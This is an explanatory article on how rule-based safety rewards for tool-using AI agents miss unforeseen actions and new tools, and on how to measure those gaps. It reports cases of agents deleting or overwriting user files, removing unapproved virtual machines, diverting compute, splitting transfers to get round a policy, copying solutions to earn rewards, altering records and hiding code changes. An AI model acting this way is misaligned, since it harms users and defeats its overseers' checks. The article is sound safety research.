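# Gaps in rule-based safety rewards for AI agents: unforeseen actions and new tools

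## What is a rule-based safety reward, and what counts as a gap in it?

A rule-based safety reward is one part of the score used to train an AI agent. It consists of written conditions on the agent's actions, each with a fixed penalty (or, less often, a bonus) that applies whenever an action meets the condition. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. Tools are functions that other programs run for the model, such as a web search, a database query, or the deletion of a file. A tool call names one tool and passes it arguments, so `delete_file("notes.txt")` is a call with a file name as its argument. A rollout is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every call and result.

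Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step training loop for tool-using agents. First, the agent works on tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated tools, which produces a batch of attempts called rollouts. Then a program computes a number, the reward, for each rollout. Finally, an update changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that shape its behaviour, so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Nobody shows the model the right action, so it learns about safety at this stage only through the reward.

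### The reward as a sum

In its simplest form, the reward is the task score minus the penalties of all rules that match a call:

$$R(\tau) = S(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \, m_i(a_t, c_t)$$

- $\tau$ is the rollout, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward it earns.
- $S(\tau)$ is the task score, for example 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 if it did not.
- $a_t$ is the tool call at step $t$, out of $T$ calls in the rollout.
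- $c_t$ is the context of that call: the user's messages and everything that happened earlier in the rollout.
- $m_i(a_t, c_t)$ is 1 if the call meets the condition of rule $i$, out of $N$ rules, and 0 otherwise.
- $p_i$ is the fixed penalty attached to rule $i$.

Some designs multiply the task score by a safety factor instead of subtracting a penalty. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines such a reward for agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. The factor drops to 0 if any step falls within a listed set of forbidden events. Multiplying by 0 keeps a high task score from outweighing a violation, which can happen when a small penalty is subtracted. The detector checks every step because an agent could trigger a hazard and then restore the visible state, and a check of the final state would miss that. The paper defines this reward but runs its reinforcement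 learning on ordinary capability tasks, after earlier safety training on example rollouts. If nobody listed an event, the agent keeps its full task score under either design, because the penalty stays at 0 or the factor stays at 1.

### A file assistant with one rule

For example, a file assistant might have the tools `read_file`, `move_file`, `delete_file` and `send_email`. Its designers write a single rule, a penalty of 2 for each call to `delete_file` without the user's confirmation. A user asks the assistant to clear three old drafts out of a folder, and the task score is 1 if the folder ends up empty. In the last row of the table, the user instead asks it to email a project summary to an outside accountant.

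| What the agent does | Task score | Penalties | Reward | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the three drafts without asking | 1 | 6 | −5 | Three drafts gone, unconfirmed |
| Asks, gets a yes, deletes them | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Moves all three to the same file name | 1 | 0 | 1 | Two drafts overwritten |
| Calls `purge_archive`, a tool newer than the rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | Three drafts gone, unconfirmed |
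| Reads the payroll file and emails it with the summary | 1 | 0 | 1 | Salaries disclosed |

The last three rows show coverage gaps, which are harmful calls, or sequences of calls, that no rule in the set matches. They receive the same reward as the careful rollout. A coverage gap is narrower than an unmatched call, which is any call to which no rule applies, harmful or not. Nearly everything a file assistant does is unmatched, since reading a file on request should not be penalized. Gaps are therefore hard to spot from the reward alone, because harmful and routine unmatched calls both receive zero.

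One gap appears when an agent uses **a known tool in an unforeseen way**. The rule checks for deletion only in the tool named for it, but `move_file` also destroys a document if it moves another file to that document's name. A similar loss reportedly happened in July 2025 to a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a directory failed, the assistant continued as if the directory existed, and its later move commands overwrote all but one of the user's files. A rule about deletion commands would not have caught those moves.

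An action's arguments can also be unforeseen. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common case, the model tried to point the HOME variable, which normally holds the location of a user's personal files, at a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A rule against all deletions would have caught this. A rule that exempted the clean-up of temporary files might well have let it through if it checked the agent's stated target rather than the actual one.

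A new tool can create a gap. For example, `purge_archive` permanently empties a folder, which is what the designers feared from `delete_file`, but the rule names only `delete_file`, so its condition is false. If the tool is added after training, there is no longer a reward, and the agent has access to a destructive tool it was never penalized for using. Sha and colleagues list "dynamic tool registration" among the extensions they leave to future work.

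Rules that check each call separately can miss **a harmful sequence of permitted calls**. The assistant would be useless if it were banned from reading files or sending email, but it can do harm by reading the payroll file and then mailing it to an outsider. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) gives a financial example. The study put two open-weight models, with no further training, in charge of a simulated bank ledger with a limit of 1,000 dollars per transfer. When asked to move 2,000 dollars, one agent made two transfers of 1,000. This broke the written policy, which also forbade splitting transfers, but a check on the size of each transfer would not have caught it.

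The formula can cover such cases because the context $c_t$ includes earlier calls. For example, a designer could penalise `send_email` to an outside address after `read_file` on a confidential file. But someone has to think of that pair first, and the number of possible pairs and longer chains grows much faster than the number of tools.

### Why new tools are routine

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a host is an AI application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host connects to each server and combines their tools into one registry for the model. Each tool's definition contains a name, a plain-language description, a schema of the arguments it accepts and, optionally, annotations about how it behaves.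 The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains that the server can notify hosts that have subscribed to such changes. The host then fetches the new list, and the model can use the new tools during an ongoing conversation.

An agent can therefore be trained on one set of tools and then work with another. Even for old tools, names are an unreliable way to identify them. The Model Context Protocol recommends that names be unique within a single server, so two servers can each offer a `search` tool, and it suggests that applications add a prefix to tell them apart. A rule that matches only the exact string `delete_file` would then miss the same tool with a prefix added. A server can also modify a tool without renaming it, so the rule still matches but may no longer fit what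 the tool does.

### The same rule in training and at run time

The condition "`delete_file` without confirmation" can be used in training, to lower a score, or in a guard. A guard is a program or model that allows or blocks tool calls at run time without changing the agent's weights. In the file assistant, a guard with this rule would block the call and ask the user to confirm.

Each time a gap in a guard lets a harmful action through, that one action is executed. In this example, the purge runs and deletes the files. Once somebody notices, an operator can add `purge_archive` to the list, and the new rule takes effect on the next call. A gap in the training reward does no harm at first, because the sandbox holds no real documents. The harm comes after deployment, from an agent whose training never penalized the action and may even have reinforced it if it helped to finish tasks. The model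 keeps that tendency wherever it is deployed, and removing it from the weights takes more training.

A guard can block forbidden actions without making an agent less likely to attempt them. Yu and colleagues measured this by running their ledger in two modes, one that recorded forbidden transfers but let them complete and one that blocked them. With blocking on, and with tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 still attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases. The guard stopped these transfers, but the agent would be dangerous wherever the guard had a gap.

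Developers use both runtime restrictions and training rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs in a sandbox with network access off by default and file edits confined to the current workspace. Users can add their own rules. OpenAI had also noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits. During reinforcement learning, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The system card lists several commands that can lose data, including `rm -rf` and `git reset --hard`, but the reward it describes depended on whether the edits survived, so it did not require a complete list of ways to destroy them.

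### From rules about replies to rules about actions

Rule-based safety rewards for language models began with chat. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy for replies into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or criticises the user's request. A second language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The total reward was the ordinary helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these estimates. The formula above is similar, but it uses the task score instead of helpfulness, hard matches instead of probabilities, and penalties set by hand instead of weights fitted to examples. Mu and colleagues' method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback and 95.8 for a model trained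 only to be helpful. The method depended heavily on the grader, whose accuracy on the propositions ranged from about 44% for the smallest model to about 94% for the largest.

Rules of this kind judge text, and in chat the harm lies in the text. A model that refuses to write dangerous instructions prevents the harm they could do. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that this logic fails once a model acts through tools. It proposes that an action should accomplish what the user intended, stay within the authority the user granted, and not be influenced by instructions that an attacker inserted. A score based on whether an agent refuses or complies cannot distinguish an agent that completes a task using a tool limited to one folder from one that completes it using a tool with access to the whole account.

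Sha and colleagues applied the rules to tool calls, though refusing bad requests remained a large part of the scheme. They trained agents to execute benign requests, refuse malicious ones and verify sensitive ones. For a sensitive request, such as removing a directory, the agent earned the reward only if it asked for approval and then obeyed the answer, which the sandbox generated at random. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.9 to 99.2 on their own test of malicious requests, and from 15.3 to 69.9 on the public benchmark Agent-SafetyBench. The model also got worse at ordinary work, with accuracy on one public test of tool use falling from 75.2 to 54.7.

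This design has a gap because the reward depends on how the request is labeled. For a request labeled benign, the agent earns the reward by making a well-formed tool call without stopping to ask for confirmation. If a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful call, the agent still earns the reward, but it loses the reward if it pauses to check.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the few general rules with a separate checklist for each training task. GPT-5.1 writes the checklist, which covers the choice of tools, their arguments, the final reply and helpfulness. Many items name tools that the agent must or must not call, or set the order in which two tools may run, how often the agent may use a tool, or the largest amount it may pass as an argument. Ordinary code checks every item except whether the agent refused, which a model judges. The reward can therefore cover some harmful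 sequences of tool calls, provided that GPT-5.1 included rules against them when it wrote the checklist.

The training data drew on 805 tools in 82 simulated environments. RUBAS cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a reward adapted from Sha and colleagues cut it to 24.2%. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the scores were close, at 24.8% with RUBAS and 26.4% with the adapted reward. On GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS cut risk from 37.1% to 28.2%, but the adapted reward destroyed the agent's ability to use tools. The finer rules therefore did better, by a margin that varied a lot between models.

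Each checklist refers to the tools of its own task, so a new tool in the training set comes with rules, but a tool that a server adds after training has none. Loye and colleagues also warn that the method may fail on novel adversarial cases outside the risk categories used in training.

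## What does training do with a harmful action that no rule mentions?

If a harmful action helps an agent finish its task and no rule penalises it, training makes that action more likely. The agent only has to try the action now and then, even without searching for loopholes, because it is rewarded like a permitted one.

### Four attempts at one task

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. As Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain, GRPO uses no separate model to estimate how good an attempt was. The other rollouts in the group serve as the baseline. Each rollout receives an advantage:

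$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the file assistant has to remove one draft from a folder within a limited number of turns. The penalty for calling `delete_file` without confirmation is now 1, to keep the numbers simple.

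| Rollout | Task score | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the draft to the archive, overwriting another document | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Deletes the draft without asking | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Asks, gets a yes, deletes the draft | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Asks, then runs out of turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Asking first worked once and failed once, so its average advantage is 0, while overwriting has an advantage of +1. Training therefore most strongly reinforces overwriting, the harmful action that no rule lists. If asking first had worked both times, it would only have tied with overwriting.

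A heavier penalty on deletion changes little. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the advantages in the table's order become +0.65, −1.72, +0.65 and +0.42, so overwriting still has a higher advantage than asking does on average. Once the agent overwrites in every rollout, all rewards are equal, so all advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing more from this task.

### What happens in real training runs

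Penalties work on the actions they list. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, using a program that penalised destructive commands as they occurred. The model committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on task success alone. Both models completed few of the tasks, about 10% and 12%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that a flat penalty for cheating let genuine performance recover during training. In both cases a program could detect the bad behaviour, which it cannot do when no rule covers the action.

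In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in environments that occasionally contained a hidden hazard. An agent could act at once or check first, but each check slightly lowered its reward. On the CAPE-Bench benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of hazardous episodes before GRPO training and 86.3% after it, while its completion rate in safe episodes rose from 64.8% to 85.9%. The other two models also became less safe. Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8.

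The reward in these experiments penalised the harm, but the harm was too rare for the penalty to outweigh the reward lost by checking. When the harm is unlisted, checking still lowers the agent's reward, and the harm carries no penalty. Dong and colleagues' remedy, which gives extra weight to the rollouts with the lowest rewards, cut Qwen3-8B's harm rate on CAPE-Bench to zero. It probably can't help with a coverage gap, because a rollout that does unlisted harm and finishes the task has one of the highest rewards in its group.

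Not every gap gets exploited. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. The judges wrongly accepted certain kinds of junk answers. The researchers multiplied how often the model produced each kind before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the kind with the highest product was the first to take over. The model hardly ever produced junk answers by itself, so the researchers had to plant them through earlier fine-tuning. Runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

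A coverage gap resembles a judge that always accepts the bad answer. If the result carries over to agents, the first gaps to worry about are those involving harmful actions that an agent already takes before training.

### Why a longer list does not settle it

A new rule about `move_file` would have to describe the harmful calls, which depend on the arguments and the state of the environment as well as the tool. A folder of 1,000 files allows 999,000 ways to move one file onto the name of another. Whether a move destroys anything that matters depends on what the target contains and whether a backup exists. One well-written condition could cover all of these moves, but the agent could still lose the document by saving an empty version over it, or by moving it to a temporary folder that another program clears at night. Each new tool brings its own arguments and interacts with the same changing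 state.

Fixing gaps one at a time also shifts training toward other gaps. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one kind of junk answer banned by rule. In the two runs where they banned the kind that had originally taken over, another kind took over instead, delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plans for simulated settings with written regulations, such as an airline's ticketing terms. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a patch to the rules, and later plans that broke a patch received no reward. Over 100 rounds in five of these settings, the model kept finding new loopholes, although its scores peaked early in most settings. Many patches addressed the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. In a separate test, penalties up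 to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes that real regulators had once had to close. Because a simulator scored written plans, these results are only indirect evidence about tool calls.

Sometimes a designer can change the environment instead of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments whose constraints the designers left implicit, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. For the file assistant, the designer could change the environment by preventing `move_file` from overwriting anything. That removes one gap permanently, provided the deployed tool behaves the same way as the one in the sandbox.

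### The reward as evidence

The problem is older than language-model agents. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as a definition of it. The designer chose the reward with certain situations in mind, so it should carry little weight in others.

Suppose the designers of the file assistant tested it only in folders where no file could overwrite another. In those tests, a reward that penalised overwriting would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it. The missing rule therefore doesn't show that the designers were willing to lose documents.

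The formal version starts with a model of the designer:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

- $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights in the written reward, and $w^*$ is the set the designer really intended.
- $\tilde{M}$ is the environment the designer had in mind.
- $\xi$ is a path that an agent would take in that environment if it followed the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the path, such as how much grass it crosses.
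- $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is at writing rewards.

A designer is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they expect. The agent therefore uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each possible intended reward is, given the reward the designer wrote. It then samples some of these possible rewards and picks the path with the best worst-case score across the sample.

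The researchers tested the method in a grid world. The designer's map contained 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map added 5% lava, which the written reward didn't mention. An agent that took the reward literally crossed the lava whenever that was shorter, while the cautious agent avoided it. In a harder version, the agent had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers for each cell. Caution still helped, but all methods did worse if a classifier first sorted the cells into known terrain types, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

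Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged limits to their method. A cautious agent also avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features. It also has to solve a planning problem explicitly, which is feasible in a small grid but not for an agent with a shell and a mailbox. The researchers expected progress to come from asking the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) took up that approach and kept the cautious planning, which can use the worst case for each state or for a whole path. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) concluded that designers who can't describe everything they care about should keep adjusting the incentives as the agent's behaviour changes.

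### The reward as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a reward to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance, but economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write one. People fail to imagine some cases, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify every condition. The parties also sometimes leave a point open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a counterpart for each of these reasons in reward design and concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

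Human contracts don't cover every situation, but they still work because they contain implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrowed the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase because she knows that other people would blame her for breaking it and might make her pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. They doubted that a fixed list of values could replace this ability, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

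They also drew on a result from economics about jobs with several parts. Paying teachers by test scores shifts their effort away from what the tests don't measure, so weakening the incentive for the measurable part can be better. In Dong and colleagues' results, task completion and harm rose together, which fits this pattern.

Later writers have mostly extended the analogy instead of turning it into a training method. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) connected it to social norms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applied it to language models, but noted that its specific implications for them remained underexplored. Today's models are trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn, and most could explain why overwriting someone's document is wrong, but training in the four-rollout example still rewards the agent for doing it.

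### Unforeseen actions on record

According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI's documentation warned that the model could assume anything not explicitly prohibited was permitted. In one internal case, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it removed three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost. A rule that only checked whether the user had approved a removal would have allowed this.

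OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that a model trained to avoid one kind of damage can still overreach more than its predecessor in other ways. OpenAI trained the models not to overwrite users' data, and the flagship model matched GPT-5.5 on a test of completing a task without overwriting that data. But in agentic coding it went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates were low. OpenAI was also trying to make the model more autonomous, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training.

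*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the agent model ROME, describes how the model took unsafe actions during reinforcement learning that nobody had requested or anticipated, including diverting computing power. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents earned rewards by copying ready-made solutions they found in their environments. The developers removed those solutions once they noticed the copying.

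Anthropic found something similar in simulated workplaces. After reporting substantial progress on earlier tests involving blackmail, it searched more broadly and found four more kinds of failure in agents, including altering records and hiding a code change.

### Could restraint spread to unlisted actions?

The four-rollout calculation treats each action separately, but updating a neural network changes weights that many behaviours share. A penalty on `delete_file` might therefore also make an agent more reluctant to overwrite files. If this effect were strong enough, a few rules could protect against many harms they don't mention.

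The penalty on deletion would discourage overwriting only if its carry-over effect were stronger than the direct reward for overwriting. In the example, deletion has an advantage of −1 and overwriting has an advantage of +1. If half of the push against deletion carried over, overwriting would still have a net push of +0.5. The carry-over also shrinks as the agent learns to delete less often, because it then receives the penalty less often.

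For training to prevent harmful actions that no rule mentions, the model would also have to generalize the right lesson. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model that learns to exploit loopholes in one setting may do so in others. Liu and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where a model trained only on historical regulations later found more loopholes in unfamiliar settings than models trained directly on those settings, by more than 15 percentage points in its best result.

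The argument is more promising for a tool that arrives after training, since the agent has never earned anything by misusing it. But the agent must have learned to be careful about destroying things in general, not just about using a tool called `delete_file`. If the rule names only one tool, both lessons fit the training data equally well. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes supervised training in which agents that never saw labels for the tools' effects tied the habit of asking to tool names and lost much of it on unfamiliar tools.

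## How can the share of harmful actions that the rules miss be measured?

Training can reinforce any harm that the rules leave out, so it matters how much they leave out. The quantity to measure is a fraction:

$$G = \frac{\text{harmful actions that match no rule}}{\text{all harmful actions}}$$

Designers can't get either number from the rule set. The file assistant's only rule covers one of its four original tools, but the share of harm it catches depends on how the agent does damage. The rule would catch almost all the harm if the agent deleted files, but almost none if the agent overwrote files instead. Designers also have no full list of harmful actions to check the rules against, and if they had one, they could turn it into rules.

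The share of harmful actions that the rules miss has to be measured on a sample collected without looking at the rules. The actions can come from generated test tasks or recorded sessions. People, a second model or a program that inspects the sandbox afterwards can label the harmful ones. The labelling may also miss harms that nobody imagined when writing the rules, which would make the measured share too low.

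The measured share also depends on whether calls or rollouts are counted. Suppose one rollout contains 40 unlisted overwrites and 39 other rollouts contain one listed deletion each. The rules miss 51% of the harmful calls but only 2.5% of the harmful rollouts. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found a similar effect when re-scoring a guard on recorded agent steps. The guard's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe steps caught with the share of alarms that were right, fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when every interaction counted equally instead of every step. Harmful interactions were much longer than harmless ones, so they dominated the original score.

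### SafeAudit: generating cases that the rules fail to stop

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, built a method called SafeAudit to find out how complete safety benchmarks are. They turned each benchmark into a set of rules, generated new test cases and counted the cases in which an agent with those rules still did harm. They didn't train the agent. The procedure has five steps:

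1. A language model reads the descriptions of the tools in one environment, such as an email assistant. It lists chains of tool calls that a real user might trigger and a point where each chain could go wrong. The main runs used 25 such patterns per environment.
2. The model turns each pattern into 20 concrete requests, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. This gives 500 cases.
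3. For every case in the existing benchmark, a model writes a rule that begins with MUST or MUST NOT and would have prevented the failure.
4. A greedy set-cover algorithm shortens the list. It picks the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, sets those cases aside, and repeats until none are left. People then remove redundant rules, which left between 7 and 20 per environment.
5. The researchers add one rule to the agent's instructions, rerun the generated cases, and set aside those that a judge model now labels safe. They go on to the next rule with the remaining cases. Any case still unsafe after the last rule counts as uncovered.

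In one of the examples that guide the generator's search for failures, a user asks the agent to forward the third-quarter financials to the billing head. The contact search returns an internal employee and an outside contractor with similar titles, and the agent sends confidential documents to the wrong one. Every tool call in the chain is of an ordinary kind, and the harm comes from the recipient passed as an argument.

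Chen and colleagues ran SafeAudit on three benchmarks, each with four environments. The table gives the uncovered rate for three small or inexpensive models, averaged across each benchmark's four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (everyday tasks) | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety (misuse of external services) | 60% | 22% | 22% |

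The paper reports that benchmarks fail to cover more than 20% of unsafe patterns overall, but every individual result on AgentHarm was below 20%.

The researchers compared SafeAudit with two simpler generators. One asked a model for unsafe cases directly, and the other, SIRAJ, worked from a fixed list of risk categories. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of 36 comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini on Agent-SafetyBench, it averaged 60%, compared with 26% for direct generation and 33% for SIRAJ. With the same agent and benchmark, switching from direct generation to SafeAudit more than doubled the measured gap. SafeAudit also instructs its generator to discard patterns that simple rules would block, so its rate is better read as a result on deliberately difficult cases than as an estimate of how often the rules would fail in ordinary use.

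The rate also differs from $G$ in its denominator. It divides the uncovered cases by all generated cases, including those that the agent would have handled safely without any rules. Suppose an agent does harm in 150 of 500 cases and the rules stop 90 of those 150. The uncovered rate is 60 out of 500, or 12%, but the rules missed 40% of the harmful cases. A careful agent can therefore get a low rate even with useless rules. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, GPT-5's rates were between 7% and 13%, while Qwen3-32B's were between 28% and 46%. An incompetent agent can also get a low rate. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 56% to 72% of simple, harmless tasks, which may partly explain its low rates in the table.

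Several checks bear on how far to trust the numbers:

- **The judge.** The main judge was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, the rate for the email environment fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, and the rate for the banking environment rose from 37.8% to 43.6%.
- **The order of the rules.** Shuffling the rules gave averages close to the main results, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 percentage points. In the paper's pseudocode, the agent sees each rule alone with the original prompt. Order would then matter only through chance variation in the agent's behaviour.
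- **Over-refusal.** Rules can look protective if they make an agent refuse everything. On 25 harmless tasks per environment, the rules cost GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku one task each time, and Llama one or two. The test was small, but it gives no sign of blanket refusal.

In most environments, more than half of the harmful cases that the rules missed followed patterns that weren't in the benchmark. The rest followed patterns that were, so the rules had failed on a known kind of harm.

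SafeAudit's rules are an imperfect stand-in for a reward because they are sentences in a prompt. An agent can ignore a sentence that covers its situation, or apply one sensibly to a situation it doesn't mention, whereas a rule in a reward either matches a call or doesn't. To measure what a reward misses, a designer could keep SafeAudit's generator, record the agent's calls, label the harmful ones, and count those with a penalty of zero. This would give $G$ directly, at least for the generated cases.

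### The Good-Turing estimate

A generator can only produce failures that its model thinks of. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed from the sample itself. I. J. Good published it in 1953 for the study of animal species, and it is known as the Good-Turing estimate. Applied to agents, it uses the number of failure types seen exactly once:

$$P(\text{next failure is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

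Here $n$ is the number of failures observed and $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once among them. Suppose testers sort 200 observed failures into types, and 12 of the types have a single example. The estimate is 12/200, or 6%, so about one in 17 further failures should be of a new type.

This works because a failure that arrived last would have been new only if no other failure in the sample had the same type, which is true of 12 of the 200 failures.

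The algebra is short. If type $k$ has probability $p_k$ and failures are independent, the chance that failure number $n$ is of a new type is

$$\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

The expected number of types seen exactly once among $n$ failures is

$$E[f_1] = \sum_k n \, p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

This is exactly $n$ times the chance above, so $f_1/n$ is the natural estimate of it.

The 6% is a share of future failures, not of all episodes. If the agent fails in one episode out of ten, only 0.6% of episodes should bring a new type of failure. The rules would miss just that 6% of failures if designers wrote a perfect rule for each type they had seen. Real rules also miss some examples of familiar types, as they did in SafeAudit, so the share they miss is probably larger.

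*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a definition that brings the two quantities closer. A failure can count as unseen if existing fixes for earlier failures would not have stopped it. For a rule-based reward, that means a failure that no existing rule would catch.

With only 200 failures, the estimate is very uncertain. A standard formula that Li and colleagues use for comparison gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

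$$0.06 + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/0.05)}{200}} \approx 0.42$$

The formula is deliberately pessimistic so that it holds for any distribution of types. Cutting its margin to 5 percentage points would take about 10,000 failures. The formula also holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance, but testers usually want to check results as they go and stop when the risk seems low enough.

Li and colleagues developed a tighter bound on the chance that the next session contains an unseen type of failure, and it stays valid however often testers check the results. They tested it by sampling repeatedly from 4,961 recorded sessions of coding agents working for real users. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%.

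### What software testers learned from it

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate from ecology to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that searches for bugs in other software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. When it finds none, testers still need to estimate the remaining risk. *STADS* treats each route through the tested software's code as a species and each input as a caught animal.

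In one example, a fuzzer tested an image library with 63.6 million inputs over 12 hours. Of the routes those inputs took through the code, 447 had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the library, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would expose a new kind of crash.

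The guarantee covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. For an agent, it likewise covers only the tasks and tools in the test. A fuzzer also adapts based on earlier inputs, which can make the forecasts inaccurate. In Böhme's example, an extrapolation after 10 minutes of fuzzing predicted that the tests would cover 71.7% of the library's statements after 15 minutes. They actually covered 83.3%, because the fuzzer had adapted.

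### Why the estimate weakens during training

An agent in training changes more than a fuzzer does. The usual guarantees for the Good-Turing estimate, such as the one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Each update to the agent's weights changes that distribution, so an estimate of 6% from last week's rollouts may not apply to the current agent.

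Li and colleagues' method depends on the fact that, for a fixed agent, the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testers see more failures. If the chance could change arbitrarily between draws, they write, the problem "would be hopeless", because earlier draws would carry no information about later ones. Their method can correct for a known difference between test tasks and real tasks, but that doesn't help when the agent itself is changing.

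Designers can still freeze a copy of the agent, test it, and repeat the test on later copies. They should avoid reusing the training rollouts for this, because GRPO's repeated attempts at one task will often fail in the same way. A type of failure that would have appeared once then appears several times, which lowers the estimate even though coverage hasn't improved.

### The grouping problem

The estimate also depends on what counts as one type. In the example with 200 failures, moving another file onto an existing one and saving an empty version over it could be counted as two types, or as a single type called "destroys existing content". If merging types leaves only 4 with a single example, the estimate falls from 6% to 2%, and if every failure is classed as "an unsafe action", it falls to zero.

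Failures lack the agreed boundaries that species usually have. Li and colleagues grouped the same failures in two ways and got 538 types with one method and 451 with the other. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied similar reasoning to data from wearable sensors and found that splitting 14 kinds of activity into 78 more specific states raised the estimated share of situations with too little data. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that a crude automatic grouping inflates the number of types seen once because it counts paraphrases as separate types.

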